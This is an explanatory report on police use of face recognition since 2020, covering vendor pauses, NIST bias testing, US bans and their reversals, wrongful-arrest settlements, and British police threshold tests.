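These conditions would serve no purpose now if the pause covered every law enforcement agency. Either Amazon is keeping them for when it lifts the pause, or it allows agencies that are not "police departments", perhaps including the FBI, to compare faces in criminal cases. The conditions omit the 99% match threshold that Amazon had recommended to police in response to the audits.

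Charles Forrest, a former employee suing Amazon in Britain, later alleged that it had sold Rekognition's face recognition to British police despite the pause. Amazon denied this, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, the Guardian reported in November 2026, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for face recognition of Palestinians. The pause applies to police, so it would not cover the army even if the army used Rekognition to compare the faces.

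### IBM and Microsoft since 2020

IBM had said in 2020 that it would stop selling "general purpose" face recognition, and that qualification later mattered. In 2023 the Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would let police and immigration officers match faces as well as fingerprints. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the platform was not a general-purpose product and was not for mass surveillance. Krishna's letter can reasonably be read that way, but it was commonly believed in 2020 that IBM had left face recognition altogether.

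Microsoft has moved in the other direction by turning a spoken promise into contract terms. In 2022 it began requiring customers to apply for access to its face recognition services and state their intended use, as it announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Existing customers had a year to get approval. Quartz reported that in 2024 Microsoft also banned face recognition "by or for" US police departments on its Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's language models. Without the ban, police might have used a general model that can interpret photographs in place of a dedicated face recognition product.

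In 2025 Microsoft merged its separate codes of conduct into one that covers all its enterprise AI services. The April 2025 version bars the use of face recognition for identification or verification by or for any state or local police department in the United States, which rules out searches that a contractor runs for a department. It also bars police anywhere in the world from running real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft can cut off customers who break the rules. But the clause on US police does not name federal agencies, so the FBI falls outside that ban, as it may fall outside Amazon's.

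Congress has still not passed a national law, which was Smith's condition for resuming sales. In September 2026, members of Congress revived a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress for biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Because Congress has never acted, two pauses meant to give it time have become open-ended.

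### Did police use fall?

A supplier's withdrawal reduces police use only if police can't easily buy a similar product elsewhere. When Smith made his pledge, he warned that "responsible companies" might "cede this market to those that aren't prepared to take a stand", and argued that only a law could prevent it. He was right about the market, though he had an interest in saying so because Microsoft wanted a law it could accept.

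Other companies already sold face recognition to police, including NEC of Japan, whose software British forces went on using, and Clearview AI, a US company that built its database from photographs copied from websites and social media. Clearview's product was arguably more intrusive than Rekognition. A police force using Rekognition had to supply its own database, typically of people it had arrested, while a Clearview customer could search for almost anyone with a photograph online. If a force switched from Rekognition to Clearview, the withdrawal of the criticised product would have exposed more people to searches.

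There is good evidence that federal agents used Clearview after 2020. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FBI clarify its training requirement for staff who used Clearview (GAO, 2023). The FBI responded that December with a policy on face recognition, so three years after the pledges it was writing rules for the technology rather than giving it up. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that the FBI's entries in the Justice Department's list of AI uses rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, and that some of the 50 involved face recognition. The list counts kinds of AI use, not searches, and part of the rise could come from fuller reporting.

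There is less evidence on local police. In January 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still campaigning against police face recognition, citing the harm it was causing (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). This shows that police were still using it, but not whether use had risen or fallen.

The pledges' effect on the number of people whom police search for, or wrongly arrest, remains unknown, because many agencies have not recorded how many searches they ran before and after June 2020 and whose software they used. In an earlier report, GAO recommended that ATF, the federal firearms bureau, track which outside face recognition systems its employees used in investigations. In March 2026 GAO still rated the recommendation as only partly addressed, because the Justice Department had put its final policy on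 hold and ATF was waiting for it. The effect on the suppliers is clearer. Amazon gave up some police sales, IBM left itself free to do custom work, and specialist companies could compete for any customers Amazon left.

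## What did the US government's own face recognition tests change?

Many of the companies that kept selling face recognition to police after 2020 send their software to NIST for testing. NIST's results have affected what developers measure, fix and advertise, but their effect on what government agencies buy is harder to establish. After a NIST study found widespread bias in 2019, the US border agency kept its supplier and said the study supported its choice.

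### How the test works

NIST is a measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department. It cannot approve or ban products, and it states that naming a product in its results is not a recommendation. Taking part in its tests is voluntary. Amazon did not submit Rekognition to the 2019 study, so the results did not cover the product at the centre of the public debate.

Developers send NIST working software, which NIST runs on government photographs that the developers never receive. They therefore can't tune their software directly to the test images, as they could with a public benchmark, but they can still learn from their scores between submissions. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the tests run continuously and a developer may submit new software to most of them every four months. NIST has also split the programme into one part for face recognition and another for related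 tasks such as estimating age.

A public ranking encourages developers to improve whatever determines their rank. In 2017, NIST began reporting demographic differences in one-to-one matching to developers, hoping they would reduce those differences. Two years later, Grother and colleagues wrote that this might have happened in some cases, but that developers had a prime incentive to cut false negatives overall. NIST planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers towards equal false-positive rates across demographic groups.

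### What the 2019 study found

The study, published in December 2019, compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It used four kinds of photograph: US police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots were labeled by race. For the other photographs, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

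According to NIST's summary, false-positive rates in one-to-one matching were higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In the application portraits, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the highest rates and East Europeans the lowest. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

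Several algorithms developed in China had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, but the study did not investigate causes.

The smaller differences in false negatives depended on photo quality. In the mugshots, which police took under standard conditions, Black people had the lowest false negative rate. In the poorer border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others.

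The results for one-to-many search were more mixed. NIST tested false positives on a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots and found higher rates for African American women. But a few developers, including the French company Idemia and Japan's NEC, had submitted algorithms whose false positive rates did not detectably differ between groups, and these were also among the most accurate.

A search algorithm can correct for bias in a way that a one-to-one algorithm cannot, because it compares a face with a whole database. If a face scores fairly high against many people in the database, a high score against one of them is weaker evidence of a match, and the software can adjust for that. Some developers do this, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025.

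In one-to-one matching, false-negative rates ranged from below 0.5% for the best algorithms to above 10% for the worst. Grother and colleagues refused to average the results across algorithms, comparing this to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A buyer normally uses one algorithm, and the average is a poor guide to how it performs.

### Small error rates and large databases

Some readers of the 2019 study asked why anyone should care about a false-match rate of, say, 1 in 10,000. NIST's answer is that a search compares one face with everybody in the database, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. For an algorithm that makes each comparison separately, the approximate rule is:

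false positives per search = false-match rate per comparison × number of people in the database

When false match rates differ between groups, the calculation has to be done separately for each group. NIST gives an invented example of a database containing 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. The first row below gives the result of searching for people who are not in the database. The second applies the same rates to a flight carrying 50 women and 200 men.

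| Invented example | False positives per 1,000 searches for women | False positives per 1,000 searches for men |
|---|---|---|
| Database of 100,000 people | 200 | 8 |
| Flight of 250 passengers | 0.5 | 0.02 |

(The rule slightly overstates high rates; the exact figure for women in the first row is about 181.) Women make up a fifth of the large database but account for nearly all the false positives. On the flight, false positives almost disappear for both sexes, but women still have 25 times as many as men. Using a small database therefore reduces the harm but doesn't make the algorithm fairer.

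### How one study supported opposite conclusions

Critics of face recognition pointed to the typical algorithm. Jay Stanley of the ACLU said that even government scientists were now confirming that the technology was flawed and biased. The study supports this as a description of the field as a whole, since most of the 189 algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, some of them very differently. It does not show that every system is that biased or that bias can't be reduced.

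Industry groups pointed to the best algorithms. Writing for the Security Industry Association, a trade body, Parker argued in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the technology worked far better across racial groups than the press had reported. He noted that NIST had named six suppliers whose search algorithms had undetectable differences in false positives, including the suppliers to the FBI and the border agency. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, titled its analysis "The Critics Were Wrong".

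Parker was right that the best search algorithms showed that bias can be avoided, and that a buyer could choose one of them. But he overstated the result when he wrote that the most accurate technologies showed undetectable differences between groups. Grother and colleagues had reported this only for false positives in one-to-many search, and only for some developers. Parker also quoted a passage describing demographic differences as "much smaller" than the roughly 35% error rate in earlier studies of gender classification. That passage comes from the chapter on false negatives, but the study's main finding concerned false positives.

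His other main argument was that most error rates were low in absolute terms. Only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false-match rate above 1% for any group. In one example, the rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. That is reassuring for unlocking a phone, but less so for searching a database. At that rate, searching a database of 1,000 Black women for another who isn't in it will produce one false match on average.

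Parker's best criticism of the study was about Somalia. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false-match rate of about 1% for people born there and only 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. He suspected that differences in how officials took or labelled the photographs explained part of the gap. That is plausible and a reason to treat the most extreme ratios with caution, but it doesn't account for the broader pattern, which appeared across many countries and in the mugshots too.

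In February 2020, he also wrote that US police had used face recognition for over a decade without a known mistaken arrest. Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams the month before, after a false match, but the case did not become public until June.

A buyer can't work out what to do from either side's reading. Grother and colleagues advised system owners to "know their algorithm" and, ideally, to test it on their own photographs.

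### The border agency kept its supplier

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photographs travellers and compares the photos with the passport and visa pictures of people booked on the same flight. HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology* reports that, after the NIST study came out, CBP defended this practice by saying that it used a high-quality algorithm from NEC, searched only small sets of pictures, and had found "virtually no measurable differential performance" between demographic groups in its own records.

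The choice of NEC was a reasonable defence, because NIST had found one NEC search algorithm to be the most accurate on many measures. But CBP named only the company, and NIST's results apply to particular versions of an algorithm. Even a matching algorithm name would not prove that the airports were running the software NIST tested, because NIST tests prototypes.

The small sets of pictures also help, as the flight example shows. A traveller who isn't matched can show a passport to staff instead.

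CBP's own records are weaker evidence. Nearly everyone who boards a flight is a genuine passenger, so the errors staff notice are mostly failures to recognise genuine passengers. If the software wrongly matched an impostor and nobody noticed, the records would count that as a successful match. The records could therefore show equal match rates for all groups even if the algorithm were much worse at telling people apart in some groups.

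CBP was already using NEC's technology when the study appeared, so the study can't have caused that choice. Earlier NIST rankings may have, since CBP said it had worked with NIST to learn how well face comparison technology performed. The known outcome is that CBP continued as before and used the study, which found widespread bias, to argue that its own system was sound.

### Checking identity online

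Two other federal decisions about checking people's identity online came more than two years after the 2019 study. In early 2022 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's shared sign-in service, Login.gov, said it would not use face recognition there until a rigorous review had shown that it could do so fairly. GSA paused over the same concern that NIST had measured, but the pause meant that Login.gov still lacked the physical or biometric check required by a federal identity standard. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that the agency had misled other agencies by telling them Login.gov met that standard. GSA ran its own study of how well remote identity checks worked for different groups, and began to offer face matching in 2024.

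The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, reversed course faster. In February 2022 it announced that it would move away from requiring face recognition for new online accounts, a check run by a private company, ID.me. Members of Congress from both parties had objected over bias, but also over privacy and over making taxpayers give a private company a scan of their face. Two weeks later the agency offered a live video interview as an alternative and kept ID.me as its supplier.

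By then, NIST's findings had made bias a respectable reason for caution, and they probably had some influence at GSA. They explain less of what happened at the tax agency, where an algorithm that was equally accurate for every demographic group would still have faced the privacy objections. Neither agency dropped a supplier because of a poor NIST score.

NIST scores have a more direct effect where a law sets a minimum score for police software, as Virginia's does. Such a law limits what a police department may buy, even if its officials never read the test results.

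### Did developers reduce the bias?

According to NIST's slides, some developers have addressed demographic differences since 2019. The study's publication can't be the whole reason, because Idemia had already publicly explained how it evened out its false positives. Developers had also been receiving earlier figures from NIST since 2017, which could have contributed.

There is better evidence that NIST gave companies a way to compete on fairness. In July 2022 it published a report on methods for summarizing demographic differences in a single number. That September, Idemia announced that it had the fairest results in NIST's tests among the 100 most accurate one-to-one algorithms, with near-identical false-match rates across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST*.

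NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives several summary measures for each one-to-one algorithm, including the ratio between the worst and best groups and the ratio between the worst group and the average. Suppose an algorithm makes one false match per million comparisons in each of three groups and 100 per million in a fourth. The worst group's rate is 100 times the best group's but only about four times the ordinary average, so a vendor that could choose its own measure could describe the gap as fourfold or a hundredfold. Because the worst group raises the ordinary average, NIST also uses the geometric mean (for four numbers, the fourth root of their product), which a single extreme value affects less. By that measure, the worst group's rate is about 32 times the average.

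### The tests in 2026

Overall accuracy is now very high. In February 2023, Idemia reached 99.88% accuracy in a mugshot search category with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. By August 2026, the gaps between vendors had narrowed, and they were competing on other abilities, such as handling large databases and matching faces in profile, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*.

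Demographic disparities persisted in the September 2026 results for one-to-one matching, although different developers took the lead, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). In NIST's slides, one algorithm from the developer Innovatrics falsely matches about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and, at the same threshold, about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

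For one-to-many search, NIST now searches a database of about 350,000 people, divided by sex and by four regions of birth. The spread is again wide. In one example, no group's false-positive rate is more than three times that of East European women. In another, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that of East European women. Part of that gap arises because the database contains more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which creates more chances for a false match. Dividing each rate by the number of women in that group reduces the ratio to roughly 60.

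Since October 2026, NIST has also required new participants in its one-to-many test to first meet a minimum standard in one-to-one matching, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026). This keeps newcomers that fall short out of the rankings, but it doesn't stop anyone from selling a weak product.

Vendors use the rankings heavily in marketing, and with so many categories many of them can find something to celebrate:

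- Idemia said in August 2026 that it was first in most of the one-to-many scenarios tested, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026).
- The American company ROC (2025) presented itself as "the leading American-made solution". Earlier that year it had advertised second place on one measure among "Western providers", which leaves out Asian competitors, as Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post ‘best in the West’ accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* reported.
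- An algorithm from Entrust rose from 289th to 178th place in one category, which Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* described as a major gain.

These claims can all be true and still be of little use to a buyer, who needs to know the error rates for the intended task and population. A high rank also doesn't show that a developer is experienced. In September 2026 TrueSight Laboratories, an American developer that the trade press called a mystery, came near the top of the one-to-many rankings soon after first appearing in the one-to-one test, according to Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (2026).

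### Why a laboratory score may not hold on the street

Most photographs in the 2019 study were posed portraits, and none came from surveillance video or the internet. Even the border pictures, the worst of the four sets, showed people standing in front of an officer's camera. False-negative rates on those pictures ranged from about 0.1% for the best algorithms to more than 10% for the worst, because faces were off-centre, cropped, turned away or low in contrast. A camera above a street will often produce worse images, so a police force will probably miss a larger share of wanted people than the algorithms missed in the tests. The extra misses may also affect some groups more than others, because poor lighting can leave darker skin underexposed and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall people at an awkward angle.

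Canmetin and colleagues, whom NIST quotes in its slides, make a broader complaint that benchmark images are "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". NIST accepts that its images don't cover every kind of poor photograph, but replies that differences in false positives appear even in good photographs. That is a sound reply to anyone who blames bad cameras for all the bias, but it doesn't help predict the false-positive rate on a particular street. Poor images can make the differences larger or smaller depending on the algorithm, and nobody has fully worked out when each happens.

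The threshold is another source of error. Operators often use the one their supplier recommends, which the supplier may have set by testing on a different mix of people. If the crowd and the watchlist include many people from a group with a high false-match rate, the system will produce more false alerts than the operator planned for. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false-match rate. It also recommends testing the system where it will run, as British police have since tried to do.

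Skipping such checks can have serious consequences. NIST's slides cite Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, found that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and in December 2023 banned the company from using the technology for five years.

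## Did findings of bias lead to lasting legal bans?

Findings of bias mostly did not lead to lasting legal bans. They helped campaigners win bans on police face recognition in several US cities and two states, but fear of surveillance and anger at police secrecy mattered at least as much. Virginia lifted its ban and New Orleans loosened its own within two years, as crime rose. Virginia's ban came back in July 2026 only because the law that had replaced it expired. Lawsuits by wrongly arrested people have produced narrower rules about how police may use a face recognition match.

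### What the first bans were for

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments from using face recognition, by a vote of 8 to 1 (Engadget, *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition*, 2019). The city policy review that led to the ban began with the false arrest of a driver, Denise Green (Mehrotra, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, 2019). A licence plate reader had misread her number plate, so her case was an argument against police surveillance technology in general.

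The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code- Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) takes the same broad view and cites no audit or error rate. It finds that face recognition will worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to "live free of continuous government monitoring". The supervisors probably knew about the research on bias, since press coverage of the ban mentioned it, and "racial injustice" may partly refer to it. But the ordinance also states that governments have long used surveillance to intimidate particular communities. They could do this just as well with error-free software. Nearby Berkeley considered a ban a month later, and the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) likewise called surveillance technology "inherently dangerous to civil liberties".

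California's state legislature relied more on error rates, and its ban was the one most clearly linked to an audit. In August 2019 the ACLU repeated its test of members of Congress on 120 state legislators, and the software matched 26 of them to other people's arrest photographs. One was Phil Ting, who was sponsoring a bill to keep face recognition off police body cameras. The bill cited both the misidentification of women, young people and people of colour and the danger of mass surveillance. It became law that October, but legislators limited it to three years, and it lapsed at the start of 2023.

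Boston and Portland, Oregon, banned face recognition over concerns about both bias and civil liberties. Boston's council voted unanimously for its ban on 24 June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's death. Ricardo Arroyo, one of the sponsors, objected to the technology's racial bias and its chilling effect on civil liberties. Portland went further that September by also banning private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public. Its city code mentions privacy and the over-surveillance of minority communities. It also mentions vendor testing that found different error rates by race and gender, which comes close to citing NIST's 2019 study.

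| | Ban passed | Main reasons in the law or debate | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | Civil rights, constant monitoring | Kept, with an exception for some devices |
| California (police body cameras) | October 2019 | Misidentification, surveillance | Expired in January 2023 |
| Boston | June 2020 | Racial bias, civil liberties | Kept |
| Portland | September 2020 | Unequal error rates, privacy | Kept |
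| New Orleans | December 2020 | Secret police use, racial bias | Loosened in July 2022 |
| Virginia (local and campus police) | April 2021 | Control over the software and its data | Lifted in July 2022, back in force since July 2026 |

### Why a ban based on error rates is easier to undo

If a council bans face recognition because the software falsely matches Black women ten times as often as white men, it loses its reason for the ban once a supplier closes the gap. Boston's police commissioner, William Gross, more or less accepted this logic in 2020 when he said he had no interest in the technology until it was completely reliable. An objection to surveillance, however, gets stronger as the software improves, because accurate recognition lets a city track anyone.

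The record fits this reasoning only loosely. San Francisco's ban, which rests on concerns about surveillance, has survived, but so have Boston's and Portland's, which rest on concerns about both surveillance and bias. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of the argument from the effects of local crime and politics. The places that reversed course did not wait for proof that the software had become fair. Error rates influenced how Virginia's legislators justified lifting the ban more than when they lifted it.

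Even a ban that stays in force can have gaps. San Francisco's supervisors later let departments keep devices with built-in face recognition, such as phones, if they need them for essential work and can't get a version without it. That change sensibly fixed a badly drafted rule. A more serious weakness emerged in 2024, when the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked police elsewhere to run face searches for them.

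### New Orleans

In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, revealed that New Orleans detectives had been getting facial recognition searches from the FBI and the Louisiana State Police, although the city had for years denied using the technology. The city council banned the technology a month later by 6 votes to 1.

The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* describes the debate. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known about the searches and argued that the software was no worse than eyewitnesses, who sometimes pick out an innocent person from a published photograph. Some council members replied that the city should ban the technology at least until it had a full policy, or until the software became more reliable and less biased. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance, a campaign group that had helped draft the ordinance, disagreed with these allies.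 He said that waiting for a technical fix was "missing the point" and that the real story was that the police had lied.

The New Orleans council ended its total ban before anyone had shown that the software was fixed. By July 2022, killings had reached levels last seen in the mid-2000s, after Hurricane Katrina, according to Insurance Journal (2022). With the mayor's support, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use face recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes. Governing reported that officers still have to ask the State Police to run the searches.

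Opponents again pointed to racial bias. Council member Lesli Harris also told police officials that "you have no data sitting here today telling me that this actually works", according to WWL-TV. She was right to object, because a low error rate would not show that the searches help to solve crimes. The majority voted for the change without that evidence. In August the council required quarterly reports on searches and arrests, but not a judge's approval, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

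Police did not keep to those limits either. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had spent two years receiving live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras. This went well beyond searching for a suspect in a listed crime.

### Virginia's ban and its replacement

The final version of Virginia's 2021 ban on police use of face recognition passed the House by 99 votes to 1 and the Senate unanimously, and police lobbyists put up little resistance, according to The Progress-Index (2021). The law barred local and campus police, but not the State Police, from buying or using face recognition unless a later state law expressly allowed it. Its wording, which is in force again in the Code of Virginia, requires any such law to keep the software under the police department's exclusive control and to make the data accessible only with a warrant, but does not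 mention accuracy or race.

Virginia's legislature voted to lift its facial recognition ban in March 2022, eight months after it took effect. Several lawmakers said they had always meant the ban to be temporary while they studied the technology, Insurance Journal reported. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed such reversals to rising crime and increased lobbying by developers. Clearview AI hired six lobbyists in Virginia, according to a Virginia Mercury report cited by Biometric Update.

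Opponents of the change raised privacy, civil rights and studies that had found higher error rates for people of colour. Scott Surovell, the Democratic senator who sponsored the bill, could answer the last objection with a test score. The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) set these terms:

- NIST must have tested the software. The algorithm must have scored at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant datasets, with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.
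- Police could search for a person they reasonably suspected of a crime, and for victims, witnesses and missing people, among others. They could not use a match to support an application for a search or arrest warrant.
- Police could not track an identified person through public places in real time.
- Each department that used the technology had to publish its policy and yearly figures on its searches. An operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a crime.
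- The whole law would expire on 1 July 2026.

Critics had used NIST's results to argue that police should not have face recognition. Virginia instead set a pass mark on NIST's test, so a supplier that scored well could cite NIST as grounds for a sale. When people object to a product because it fails a test, one possible response is a rule that allows products that pass. That response is fair if the pass mark measures the fault that people objected to, but Virginia's largely did not.

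### What the 98% score left out

NIST's main finding in 2019 was about false positives, whereas a true-positive rate measures how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database.

The state's purchasing officials made the gap wider when they applied the rule. The Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025) shows that, for one-to-many searches, they used results with the match threshold set to zero. The software passed if it usually put the right person at the top of its list. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the person they want is in the database in only 500 of them. The software puts the right person first in 490 of those, which is 98%. In the other 500 searches it still names somebody, and that person is always the wrong one. More than half of the top candidates are therefore innocent, but the algorithm passes.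 (The numbers are invented.)

An algorithm could also qualify on NIST's one-to-one tests alone, although police mostly need one-to-many searches. The officials were stricter than the law in one respect, requiring a score of 98% on three or five datasets, depending on the test, instead of one. They repeated the condition that demographic differences be "minimal" but set no numerical limit. Clearview AI's algorithm was on the approved list.

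The law was less strict than some descriptions suggested. Insurance Journal reported in March 2022 that software would have to reach 98% "across all demographic groups", and the summary in the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police, says the same. The law as enacted contains no such requirement. *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, a law review article, warned that the bill's shortcomings could harm people of colour most.

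The other safeguards were better targeted. The ban on using a match to get a warrant applied regardless of the software's accuracy, and it addressed the mistake behind several known wrongful arrests, in which police relied on a match without enough other evidence.

### Permission that hardly anyone used

Virginia's 2022 law required a state agency to report on how police were using facial recognition and how accurate it was for different groups. No department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 said they had not used the technology and three said they had. Two of those three had not reported their use because they wanted to protect investigations,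 which the law allowed, and the third did not know it had to report.

Among departments that had never looked into the technology, 67 cited a lack of money, 57 had never thought of it and 37 lacked staff. Complaints about the state's policy and reporting rules came up only eight times. The State Police had face recognition software but reported no searches from 2022 to 2024, and stopped using it in March 2024. The 2022 permission therefore seems to have led to few searches, mainly because departments lacked the money or the interest. However, the survey relied on departments' own accounts, and New Orleans shows that these can be very inaccurate.

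The 2022 law expired on 1 July 2026, and the 2021 ban took effect again for local and campus police (Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*). The legislature had set the end date four years earlier and passed no extension, probably in part because so few departments would have missed the permission. The ban has never covered the State Police, and the section that required them to use NIST-tested software (Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*) expired on the same day.

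California and Virginia both let a law expire, with opposite results. Police in California regained a power because the expiring law was a ban, while police in Virginia lost one because the expiring law was a permission. Where legislators put the end date may matter more to whether a restriction lasts than the evidence in the law's preamble.

### The federal moratorium bill

Democrats in Congress introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 June 2020 and reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. The latest version, dated 25 September 2026, would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and cut off federal grants to states and cities that did not pass matching bans (Mills 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

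The bill has never reached a vote in either chamber, so no roll call shows who stopped it or why. It likely stalled in part because it goes much further than the local bans did. Virginia's 2021 ban, for example, exempted the State Police, who already had a system. The federal bill would apply to agencies with much to lose from a ban. Customs and Border Protection is extending face recognition to all non-citizen travellers during 2026, and immigration officers have gained new identification tools, as Mills reports. The bill's condition on grants would also push states to ban technology that many of their police forces want.

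Party politics is another obstacle. All five sponsors Mills names are Democrats, although members of both parties objected when the tax agency required face recognition. A more modest bill might also have failed. In 2020 and 2021, the House passed a police reform bill that included narrower limits on federal officers' use of face recognition, but the Senate did not pass it.

The sponsors still cite the racial gaps in false positives that NIST found in one-to-one matching in 2019. But police mostly run one-to-many searches, in which a few of the best algorithms showed no detectable gap. An opponent could therefore propose allowing only high-scoring software, as Virginia did. That would not address the sponsors' other argument, that the government should not be able to track people wherever they go.

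### Did named victims achieve more than error rates?

The best-known case is that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to grainy footage from a shop. His case became public on 24 June 2020, the day Boston voted for its ban and the day before the federal moratorium bill appeared. Both measures were already well advanced, so his case can't have started them.

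Williams's case also did not persuade legislators who had other priorities. Detroit's council renewed its contract for the software three months later. In Virginia's 2022 debate, the delegate Marcia Price described how an officer had told Williams that "the computer said you did" it and asked why the state should allow police to use such a tool, but the bill passed.

Williams got further by suing Detroit, which settled in June 2024, paid him $300,000 and accepted some of the strictest police rules on face recognition in the country. Officers may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or put its top candidate straight into a photo line-up and treat a witness's choice as confirmation. The software picks people who look like the suspect, so a witness is likely to make the same mistake. The police must review earlier cases in which they used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.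 A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Williams's case led Detroit to act when published error rates had not, mainly because he could sue over his wrongful arrest, and the city then had to pay, settle or defend itself in court. A published error rate gives nobody grounds to sue a police force. Research on bias still had a role, since the settlement requires officers to learn that the technology misidentifies people of colour more often. But the process took four and a half years, and the settlement binds only Detroit and lets its police keep using the software.

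The Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid also combined incidents with a failure to test. The commission said that staff had followed or searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl, after false matches, and that false matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It also faulted the company for not checking the system's accuracy before using it. However, Rite Aid had switched the system off in 2020, after a Reuters investigation and more than three years before the order. The five-year ban therefore prevented a return to the technology and warned other retailers, but did not stop a system in use. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, less than halfway through the ban.

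Wrongful arrests have continued where Detroit's settlement does not apply. The ACLU filed new suits over false matches in Maryland in April 2026 and in Florida in June, and the moratorium bill's sponsors are citing both in support of the bill. McConvey (2026) writes in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in the Florida city treated the software's candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest when they should have treated them as leads. A more accurate algorithm would make such arrests rarer, but a rule like Detroit's would address the police's mistake directly.

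## What did British police do when their own tests found bias?

British police acted on findings of bias in two recent cases, but only briefly. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software every force uses to search a national collection of custody photographs gave more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised its match threshold, then reversed the change a month later because forces were getting fewer leads. Essex Police stopped using live face recognition on much weaker evidence of bias, in a case that came to light in March 2026. It worked with the supplier on the software and said it would start using it again. Both tests examined products that police were already using, so it was clearer which system the results described than in NIST's tests, where companies send prototypes.

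### The threshold that lasted a month

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, can search it for similar faces. Police call this retrospective face recognition, to distinguish it from live face recognition, in which cameras scan people as they walk past. The Home Office buys the software from Cognitec, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results.

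The Home Office had some warning of bias before 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes tests the department ran in 2022, a year after it upgraded the software. The new version returned seven times as many correct matches, but it gave more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied across racial groups. In winter 2023 the department commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, while working to increase the number of searches.

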